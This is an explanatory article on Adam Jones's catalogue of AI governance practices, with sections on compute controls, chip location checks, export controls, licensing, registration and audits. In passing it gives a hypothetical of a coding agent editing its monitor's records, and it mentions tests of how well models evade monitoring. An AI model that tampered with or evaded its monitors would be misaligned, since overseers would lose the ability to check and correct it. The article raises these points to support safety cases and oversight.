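# Adam Jones's "The AI Regulator's Toolbox", a catalogue of AI governance practices

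## What the catalogue contains, how it was made and where it is taught

Adam Jones's *The AI regulator's toolbox* is a catalogue of practical measures that governments, regulators and AI companies could use to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Jones published it in August 2024 on his own website and on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. At the time he worked at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and governance. The catalogue has 25 main headings, which cover either a single practice, such as licensing AI developers, or a family of practices, such as ways to label AI-generated images and text.

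Developers make an AI model by training it, which means running learning algorithms over very large amounts of data, much of it from the public internet. This takes a lot of computing power, or "compute", which engineers count in operations such as additions and multiplications. Developers then deploy the model, meaning they put it to use or let customers use it. Jones mainly had in mind "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

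### How Jones came to write it

The catalogue grew out of a short list of governance approaches that Jones wrote for BlueDot's AI alignment course, which is about getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He says the list was in the exercises for session 7. BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* (2024), written for the March 2024 run of the course, puts what looks like the same exercise in session 6. BlueDot issued a new plan that June, so the numbering may have changed.

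Each student had to investigate one intervention before class, then had six minutes in class to explain it to a partner. Two or three of the partners then told the whole group, from memory, what the intervention is, how it reduces AI risks and what work people have done on it so far. To prepare, a student needs a definition and somewhere to start reading, which most entries in the catalogue roughly provide.

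Several AI governance professionals told Jones that his short list might be the best they had seen, but its definitions were extremely brief, and readers had to sign up to a course website to see it. He wrote the longer version as his project for BlueDot's governance course, which he was taking as a BlueDot employee to check its quality and get a better international picture of the subject.

Jones mainly wanted to help newcomers contribute. Many people on BlueDot's courses wanted to work on AI governance but did not know where to begin, and he thought new contributors often started with unproductive work. People he knew in the field had also complained that there was little research on the practices available to governments.

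A secondary aim was to get people to use terms such as "evaluation" consistently. Jones uses the word for standardised tests of a model. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) also counted red-teaming, which is open-ended probing for weaknesses, and experiments on how much a model helps a person do something. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, defined it broadly enough to include some research into models' inner workings. Jones could not find a published definition from METR, another testing organisation. A law that required "evaluations" without defining them could therefore lead different testers to do quite different work.

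An early draft listed the people and organisations working on each practice. Jones removed the list because he could hardly find anyone for some practices, many of the people he did find objected to being listed, and the list would soon have been out of date. A few names remain in the entry on evaluations.

### The 25 headings

Jones grouped the practices by the stage of an AI system's life where each fits best, with a final group for those that apply throughout.

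| Stage | Heading | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Compute governance | Regulating AI through the supply, sale and use of chips |
| | Data input controls | Filtering dangerous material out of training data |
| | Licensing | Requiring official permission for a developer or a training run |
| | On-chip governance mechanisms | Tamper-resistant chip features that let others verify or restrict a chip's use |
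| | Safety cases | Structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy |
| Post-training | Evaluations | Standardised tests of what a model can do or tends to do |
| | Red-teaming | Open-ended probing for weaknesses, often by outside experts |
| | Third-party auditing | Inspection by independent experts |
| Post-deployment | Abuse monitoring | Watching for suspicious patterns of use |
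| | Agent identification | Ways to tell which AI agent is acting, and for whom |
| | Customer due diligence | Checking who users are and what risk they pose |
| | Human in the loop | Leaving the final decision to a person |
| | Identifiers of AI or non-AI content | Watermarks, provenance records and similar labels |
| | Input/output filtration | Screening prompts and responses |
| | Progressive delivery | Releasing a system to small groups first |
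| | Responsible disclosure programmes | Channels and rewards for outsiders who report problems |
| | Right to object | Letting people challenge AI decisions that significantly affect them |
| | Transparency requirements | Duties to disclose information about systems or companies |
| Cross-cutting | Analysis functions | Identifying risks, studying incidents and interviewing company staff |
| | Audit logging | Keeping records of key events for later investigation |
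| | Cyber and information security | Protecting models from theft and other systems from AI-assisted attack |
| | Policy implementation | Writing standards and laws, and designing regulators |
| | Societal adaptation | Changing society's systems so that a dangerous capability does less harm |
| | Taxes | Sharing very large profits, taxing automation and rewarding safe behaviour |
| | Whistleblowing | Protecting insiders who report problems and giving them somewhere to go |

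Seven of the headings have sub-entries. Cyber and information security, for instance, has five. Counting these, the catalogue has 44 entries.

Jones acknowledges that the stages are approximate. Safety cases, for example, come under pre-training, although a company could equally use one to decide whether to deploy a finished model. Jones lists the practices within each stage alphabetically, so their order doesn't reflect their importance.

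Jones gives his opinions inside the entries, so someone who read only the headings might think every item equally promising. He considers much of the work on AI standards fairly low quality, with little technical detail and almost nothing on catastrophic harm. He doubts that a tax on automation would do much about the most serious risks. He thinks watermarks, which are markers embedded in AI output, generally fail against people who set out to remove them, though they may still deter lazy or inexperienced misusers.

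### How an entry works: customer due diligence

A typical entry opens with a one-line summary and then explains how the practice would operate. Many also describe difficulties and work that still needs doing, and each ends with a line for introductory reading. Jones wanted each entry to make sense on its own, so that a reader could go straight to it.

The entry on customer due diligence takes its method from financial services, where firms have to check their customers in order to prevent financial crime. Jones breaks the process into four steps. A firm will usually:

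- identify the customer, by asking for details that could single them out and, in the case of a company, for details of who ultimately owns it
- verify those details, for example by reviewing identity documents and a selfie video
- understand who the customer is and how they will use the service, which might mean consulting company registers, fraud databases and credit reference agencies as well as asking the customer
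- assess the risk and draw up a profile, which may then determine what activity would count as suspicious.

The firm repeats the assessment regularly. If it finds something very suspicious, it files a report with law enforcement.

Jones thinks AI companies could adopt this process as it stands. They would use the risk profile to help decide which capabilities a customer could use, alongside prompt filters and abuse monitoring. He expects the risk assessment to change most, because the company might have to judge whether a person has a reasonable justification for a particular capability.

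Jones thinks a professor of synthetic biology at a recognised laboratory should be able to ask an AI system about synthesising new pathogens, but that questions from the same account about carrying out cyberattacks might be suspicious. If a security testing firm breaks into its clients' systems with their permission, can prove its identity and appears legitimate, the AI system should help it with cyberattacks, but questions about pathogens would cause concern. Jones would refuse a customer who claims to be a security tester but whose claimed identity has some inconsistencies and who may have loose ties to a hostile state's intelligence services. The AI company might also report this customer to the authorities.

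These cases are fairly easy to judge. The professor has an institution, the testing firm has a business record, and the third customer's story is not credible once checked. A self-taught security researcher with no employer would be harder to assess. The entry does not cover how such a person should be treated, or how much personal information an AI company would need to collect to tell whether they are legitimate.

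The practices in the catalogue often come from other industries. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the programmes for reporting faults come from cybersecurity. In the section on abuse monitoring, Jones suggests that much of the valuable work is finding out what works well in other industries and copying it.

### Practices with nothing suitable to read

Jones put three question marks in place of a reading for customer due diligence. A footnote explains that he could not find a good introduction focused on governing advanced AI. Nine other entries have the same question marks, and the entry on the design of regulators lists only a reading that is not about AI.

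Five of the 11 are post-deployment practices:

- customer due diligence
- progressive delivery
- channels for reporting problems
- sharing those reports
- the right to object.

The other six are cross-cutting:

- monitoring compliance through public information
- securing the environments in which models run
- securing a company's internal process for approving changes
- the design of regulators
- taxes other than windfall clauses and robot taxes
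- a body to receive whistleblowers' reports.

That is a quarter of the 44 entries, and none of them is in the pre-training or post-training groups. A newcomer in 2024 could find an accessible introduction to chip controls, licensing, safety cases or model testing, but much less on how to run an AI service safely from day to day or how a regulator should organise itself.

The count depends on one person's search, and Jones accepted only readings that were free and easy for a beginner to follow. He required them to be free because most policy professionals cannot get past journal paywalls. In a comment on the same forum, he also complained that more and more governance researchers, especially those coming from other academic fields, seemed intent on publishing where policymakers could not read them. Some of the 11 gaps may therefore exist only because the relevant research is behind a paywall.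 Jones asked readers to send him anything that met his conditions.

### Earlier surveys of the field

Jones wrote the catalogue partly because he found existing summaries too general. He observed that they might describe jobs in policy development, advocacy and implementation without specifying what the policies would contain.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) is an overview of this kind. It arranges the work on a spectrum, from research into what the high-level goals should be and then into plans for reaching them, to turning that research into concrete policies, advocating for those policies, and finally implementing them in the civil service and elsewhere. The overview can help readers work out what sort of job might suit them, but it doesn't explain what a licensing scheme would require of a developer. Clarke guessed that only about 60 people were then working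 in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. A group that small may have needed an overview of roles more than details of particular policies.

Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023) has an aim much closer to Jones's. Maas wanted to consolidate the field, make it more accessible and allow clearer conversations. His literature review covers far more ground than Jones's catalogue. It surveys research on the nature of the problem, the options for dealing with it and what policymakers should do. Concrete proposals are part of the last category, which also includes work on priorities and general principles for good regulation.

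Some of the proposals in Maas's review have direct counterparts in the catalogue, including licensing, safety practices inside AI companies and controls on the inputs to AI. Jones has no heading for others, such as temporary or permanent pauses on AI development, new international research hubs, and agreements between two or more states. The catalogue mentions treaties mainly as something that governments would need to verify, for instance with the help of features built into chips. The title partly explains the difference, since a regulator cannot sign a treaty, although Jones does include a heading for taxes, which regulators usually cannot set either.

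Jones thought the works closest to his were his own earlier list and the UK government's guide to emerging processes for frontier AI safety. The guide focused on practices that companies were already adopting, so it left out compute governance. A collection of open problems in technical AI governance came out after he had written most of the catalogue.

### Liability and insurance

One reader liked having a comprehensive list but suggested that Jones add proposals to greatly increase AI companies' liability to third parties (people harmed by an AI system who had no contract with its developer), and perhaps to make the companies carry insurance. The reader cited an introductory article on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to hold developers strictly liable, even if they took reasonable care. Jones posted the message,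 lightly edited, as a comment under the article.

The reader was unsure where insurance would fit. If insurers price risk accurately, a developer with more dangerous systems pays a higher premium, which acts like a tax on the harm the developer might cause to others. The reader therefore considered placing insurance under "Other taxes", but found that odd too and suggested a different heading, "incentive alignment strategies". This would cover taxes, liability and insurance, which all work through a company's incentives rather than direct orders.

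The catalogue has no entry on ordinary liability, though its "Other taxes" entry comes close. There, Jones suggests a levy on AI companies to pay for harms that can't be traced to a particular system or that were caused by a company that has gone bankrupt. His model is the UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which covers accidents caused by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A fund of this kind is meant for harms that ordinary liability cannot cover.

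The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had already proposed liability in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the pause*, as the fourth of seven recommendations. Five of the others have close equivalents in the catalogue: audits, controls on computing power, capable national agencies, measures against leaks of AI models, and standards for AI-generated content. For the remaining one, public funding for safety research, the catalogue has only a loose equivalent, Jones's suggestion of tax deductions for companies that invest in such research.

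### Use in courses

MIT AI Alignment, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a fellowship on AI safety. The catalogue is one of five core readings for Week 7, which covers governance and liability. Several of the other readings date from 2025, so the group was still assigning the catalogue about a year after it came out.

The session starts with liability, moves on to compute governance and US export controls, and ends with a survey of regulatory tools, where the catalogue is used. The catalogue plays a supporting role, since the week's three learning objectives concern the earlier topics and none requires fellows to know the wider range of practices. The reading list also fills some of the catalogue's gaps. Two of the core readings cover regulation and liability in general terms, and the further readings include the tort law article that Jones's correspondent had recommended.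 They also include a 2023 proposal that companies renting out computing power check their customers, which is at least related to the introduction to customer due diligence that Jones could not find.

The public resource lists for BlueDot's own 2024–2025 governance course omit the catalogue from three units where one might expect it: *Unit 4*, titled "The AI Policy Toolkit", *Unit 5*, on how governments regulate AI today, and *Unit 7*, on proposals. The lists do include some works that Jones recommends. *Unit 5* has the overview of AI regulation that he suggests to people drafting laws, and *Unit 7* has his suggested introduction to compute governance, which is also a core reading at MIT.

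BlueDot now offers a free course called *Frontier AI Governance*. It takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks and has six units, each with readings, exercises and a two-hour discussion. BlueDot designed it for engineers and researchers curious about policy, professionals in fields such as law, economics and diplomacy, and people considering a career in AI governance.

In one of its exercises, *Face off*, students assume that countries can coordinate and compare two complete plans. Plan S is a moratorium on frontier AI development, while Plan A allows development to continue only with verification and under safety conditions. The same team wrote both plans and prefers Plan A, so students also read a summary of a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does advocate a shutdown.

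For each plan, students trace the steps from the intervention to a good outcome. They look for the hardest thing the plan depends on and the failure that would do the most damage. They compare how much each plan would concentrate power, how competent the institutions would need to be, and when development could restart or speed up. They may reject both plans if they name a premise the two share and explain what follows from rejecting it.

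This exercise differs from reading the catalogue, where each entry stands alone and a student can learn about licensing without asking what else would have to be in place first. Jones was also interested in plans. He wrote a post on the main paths and strategies for AI safety, and he told another forum user that people at BlueDot had been thinking about what makes a plan good. For one question in the exercise, students have to decide what both plans would need to have built before a crisis. The catalogue describes several plausible answers, such as a register of who owns the most advanced chips or a secure way to log how people use them.

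## Controls on chips and computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI through its chips, for example by keeping a register of who owns them. Jones's argument for it starts from what a developer needs to train a model: algorithms, data and computing power. Developers generally know the algorithms already. Large language models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and Jones thought most progress since then had come from giving it more compute and data. Most of the data is also public.

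Advanced chips are much harder to obtain. In 2024 one AI chip cost $30,000 to $40,000, and companies such as Meta intended to buy hundreds of thousands. Even 100,000 would have cost $3 billion to $4 billion. A few companies also dominated the supply chain. Jones gave these shares for 2024:

- Nvidia, a US company, designed 80–95% of AI chips
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured 90% of the best chips
- ASML, in the Netherlands, made all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the finest circuits into silicon.

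Jones compares this to building a house, where ASML supplies the heavy equipment, TSMC is the builder and Nvidia is the architect. A government with authority over any one of them could affect most of the world's supply. But buyers have some choice of designer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a sample record of an AI company's computing that lists Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. A rule for only Nvidia would not cover those chips.

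Jones names three things a government could do with this influence:

- **Know who has the chips.** Chip companies would declare their buyers, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would declare their customers. Regulators could then supervise the largest users most closely.
- **Deny chips to adversaries.** A government could ban sales of the best chips to certain countries.
- **Require hardware safeguards.** Chips could carry features that let other countries check whether their owner is keeping to a treaty on AI.

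These proposals generally apply only to large concentrations of the most advanced chips, which Jones put at less than 1% of high-end chips.

A register would need to cover much more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, although Epoch AI expected the leading companies' share to grow.

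### What a chip could check or record

Jones describes four on-chip mechanisms for verifying or restricting how a chip is used. Many designs would keep the owner's code and data hidden from the regulator.

A chip with a usage counter counts the operations it performs and stops after a set number, until it receives a cryptographic key that unlocks more. The regulator's system could issue keys automatically to owners who comply with the rules, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. A chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 sustains in training, would use up an allowance of 3 × 10²¹ operations in about 90 days. A smaller allowance would stop a smuggler sooner, but honest owners would also depend more on the key system working.

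Usage logs record key events while a developer trains or runs a model. Jones suggests they could support future treaties banning dangerous AI development, much as better ways of detecting nuclear tests helped make a test ban possible. Model authentication goes further by restricting a chip to vetted models. This could stop a company from deploying an untested model, but it would also give whoever approves the models a great deal of power over what people can do with their own hardware.

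The fourth mechanism, an approximate location check, relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal can have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It is probably much closer, because signals travel more slowly through optical fibre and the chip takes time to compute its answer.

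A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because it might be on another continent or in the next building on a congested network. The owner of a distant chip can't speed up its replies, but a thief who extracted its secret key could put the key in a device near the server to send fast replies, so the key has to be in tamper-resistant hardware.

The server's position also matters. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China. With several servers, a regulator could draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

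### Export controls and smuggling

The US was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China when Jones wrote, but some have reached the country anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

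In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a Sputnik (2026) article based on an NBC report. Sputnik is a Russian state news outlet. The article also says that in June the US Commerce Department closed a possible loophole for sending advanced chips through third countries to countries under a US arms embargo.

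Part of the dispute in Congress is about what Nvidia knew. According to Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, Huang's defence is that the company did not know. A Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. A register of chip owners would give investigators a place to start in such a case, if someone checked the entries against the chips.

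Developers can also get round the controls without smuggling chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where their owners say they are. Jones's proposal that cloud companies declare their customers would be more useful here.

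The controls are still in dispute. Senate Democrats pressured President Trump over his dealings with China's leader, Xi Jinping, when the two met in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By late November, Congress was considering bills on chip tracking and on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and new export controls were possible, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

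### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to Jones's location check is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By 18 November legislators were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always becomes law. They expected a final text in December.

Under the committee's version of the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but it would not have to be on the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose any of about four options, including inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,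 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals among the others. The bill could therefore become law without putting any new feature into a chip. Because it is aimed at diversion, it would not require usage counters or model authentication.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move things off site beforehand. Random or very short-notice visits would fix this fairly cheaply, whichever other option the department chose.

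It is less clear whether chipmakers can build a good location check. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

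Both sides have money at stake. The chipmakers worry about losing exports, and Sputnik notes that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology themselves. The industry calls the technology untested, which suggests that location checks were not yet routine in early 2026.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

Jones justifies watching the biggest users of compute on the grounds that compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a rough proxy for its risk. By early 2025, Caputo (2025) was questioning the link between scale and capability in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that developers would progress by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting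 a model reason for longer before it answers.

Lawmakers, for example in California, have used 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for frontier models. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A threshold at that level, on its own, would therefore miss some of the year's most capable models.

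Capability can also rise a long way after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for doing tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports these numbers, cautions that the two companies measured loss on different data and that the index scores came from different test set-ups. Comparing models from one company is probably safer than comparing models across companies, and it is enough to show that a limit on pretraining alone would miss large gains in capability.

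### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Most benchmarks, or standard tests, are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They then related a model's capability, C, to the operations used in training, F:

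C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

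Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. After two years at this rate, it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the Llama families gave different values of k. The table shows how much this matters.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Bottom of the range | 10²⁶ |
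| 4× | Llama 2 models | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 models | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 50× | Top of the range | 4 × 10²² |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates. They also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

Even the central estimate would be a serious problem for chip controls. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100 chips, costing around $1 billion at the prices Jones quoted. Finishing 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take 900, costing about $30 million. Many more organisations could afford the smaller number of chips, and a regulator would find them much harder to notice.

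Rapid algorithmic progress also weakens the first step of Jones's argument. If much of a company's lead comes from secret methods, then not all algorithms are widely available, and protecting the secret ones from theft becomes another form of control.

### What compute controls can still do

Kaplan's disclosure worried some people who favour international agreements based on monitoring compute. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, calls it "really bad news" for most such proposals, including Plan A, the conditional plan that BlueDot's students study. According to the post, Plan A would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters can use them, a secret project becomes easier.

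Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in a reply that the disclosure covers most but not all Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more. The important figure is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Reproducing it would then still take 10²⁶ operations. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A fall in the compute required makes controls less effective without making them useless straight away.

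Compute also matters beyond the final training run, and Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Researchers use some of this computing power to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone, for instance with AI assistants, speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles its speed. On this view, regulators should pay more attention to a company's total research compute and less to the size of any one model.

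Dean and Larsen propose doing that by having each company log all its computing by purpose, then publish the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown would cut this share from 66% to 20%. The proposal resembles Jones's usage logs, except that the company would keep the records. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version would not be robust enough, because companies would be under pressure to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

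Regulators could also keep a threshold and update it, as Jones expected they would have to. To track a fixed capability at the sixfold rate, they would need to halve the threshold about every four and a half months. The rules would then cover more and more developers, including many far from the frontier. A regulator interested only in the most capable models wouldn't need to lower the threshold so quickly, but would have to accept that older capabilities will spread. Anthropic's own proposal relies instead on tests of finished models, including how well they can evade monitoring, and on how much of the development work AI is doing. These are closer to the risk than a count of operations, but harder to measure.

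Jones did not expect controls on dangerous capabilities to last. He thought they might become unworkable as training got easier, for instance if anyone could train a model as capable as GPT-4 on a laptop. He suggested using the controls to give society time to adapt, for example by improving cybersecurity for energy grids, healthcare and food supply chains, so that dangerous capabilities do less harm when they spread.

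The efficiency figures give a rough estimate of that time. If chip controls leave a country with a tenth of the leader's compute but the same algorithms, it would match the leader's present capability in about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. It would take 20 months at a fourfold rate and nine months at a twentyfold rate. Hospitals could install many software updates in that time, but replacing old equipment that can't be updated would probably take longer. Governments would therefore need to start replacing it before the first developer reaches the dangerous capability.

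## Licences and outside audits

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can get. Under a licensing system, a company with enough computing power would still need official permission before it trained or deployed a model above a certain level of capability.

Jones describes two forms of licensing. A regulator could license the organisation, as with banks, or approve a particular large training run, as with clinical trials. A licence for the organisation would probably depend on things that change slowly, such as its security and how it makes decisions, and the company could then train several models without asking again. Approving each run would give the regulator a closer look, but the model wouldn't exist yet to be tested, so the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, perhaps based on the company's smaller models.

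Jones gives four warnings about licensing:

- It could concentrate market power in a few companies.
- It could slow the spread of beneficial uses of AI, including some that would help society cope with dangerous ones.
- It could make regulators overconfident.
- Firms could use their licensed status to promote harmful products that the licence doesn't cover, as some have in financial services.

Regulators and customers can both mistake a licence for proof of safety, so a lot depends on what the regulator checks before granting one.

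### What a regulator would check

A developer applying for a licence could submit a safety case. It would define the system, identify unacceptable outcomes and justify its assumptions about how people will use the system. It would then break the system into parts and assess the risk from each part and from the ways they interact. For example, an AI agent that writes software and a second program that monitors it might each be safe enough alone, but they are unsafe together if the agent can edit the monitor's records.

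The evidence could come from three other practices in the catalogue. Evaluations are usually automated, so they are easy to repeat. Jones cites WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Red teams examine one particular system, including the tools connected to it, and can turn the weaknesses they find into evaluations for later models. Auditors also examine how the company built the system and where it runs.

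Jones suggests that a red team or auditor could write a "risk case" arguing against the developer's safety case, and that the regulator could consider both. This should make overconfidence less likely, but the regulator would still need staff who could judge technical disputes.

### Registration instead of permission

New York and the European Union have both stopped short of licensing. The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

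The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). But the Commission has to act first, whereas a licensing scheme would require the developer to show that its model was safe enough before going ahead.

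In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for registering the models themselves. Governments already register land, companies, cars and pesticides, partly because they can't regulate things they don't know about. When Hadfield wrote, the US had no register specifically for AI, though China had registration schemes for algorithms and chatbots.

AI models are harder to examine than most technologies. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, and inventors who want a patent have to publish how their invention works. AI companies protect their most advanced models with trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and even the companies can't fully explain how the models work.

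Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a register in July 2023. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would tell the government:

- how much compute and data it used, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model has
- what the data was and where it came from
- what tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

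The developer wouldn't have had to pass any test, and the government would have kept the information confidential. The proposal would have started with models just larger than GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge of models above that size. The threshold wasn't meant to mark where danger began.

Businesses buying a model or its services would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. If the government discovered a serious risk, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. This makes the proposal more like licensing than it first appears, although the government couldn't demand a safety test at the start. It would also need to decide what evidence justified a suspension.

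The off-switch also works mainly through buyers, so it would probably not affect a model that a developer used only internally, for example to help build its next model.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names AI that helps build more capable AI as one of his main concerns. His outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this limit. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and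 undesirable.

The power to block training resembles Jones's idea of approving individual training runs. But if the government has to step in to stop a run, the power is weaker than a licence, because training goes ahead whenever the government does nothing.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has got regulation to serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

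Some people who want regulation have a similar worry. After an earlier essay by Amodei in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

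Jones's warning about market power depends on which companies would find the rules hardest to meet, not on Amodei's motives, which nobody outside Anthropic can be sure of. Large companies can afford teams of evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. If every developer has to move at the same pace, the leaders keep their lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, as one would expect either if the rules suited established companies or if their leaders were worried about the risks.

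A waiting period affects the company with the strongest model first. During a 90-day wait, a rival six months behind could close up to half the gap if the rule didn't yet apply to it. This would put Anthropic, as a leading developer, at a real disadvantage.

The charge seems unproven, and much depends on who has to comply. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt most start-ups, while requiring every developer to get outside approval would favour the companies that already have approval.

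### Jones's obstacles to audits

Amodei's plan and most forms of licensing need outsiders to check what companies tell the government. In 2024 Jones thought outside audits were difficult for four reasons:

- Sharing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, creates a security risk, because anyone who copies them has the model.
- It was unclear how auditors could study a model's inner workings through an API, the connection that software uses to send requests to the model.
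- Auditors had no well-regarded, comprehensive standards or certifications.
- Companies find it a headache when auditors discover problems, and no law required them to allow audits.

Access has improved for a few auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, for instance to internal documents.

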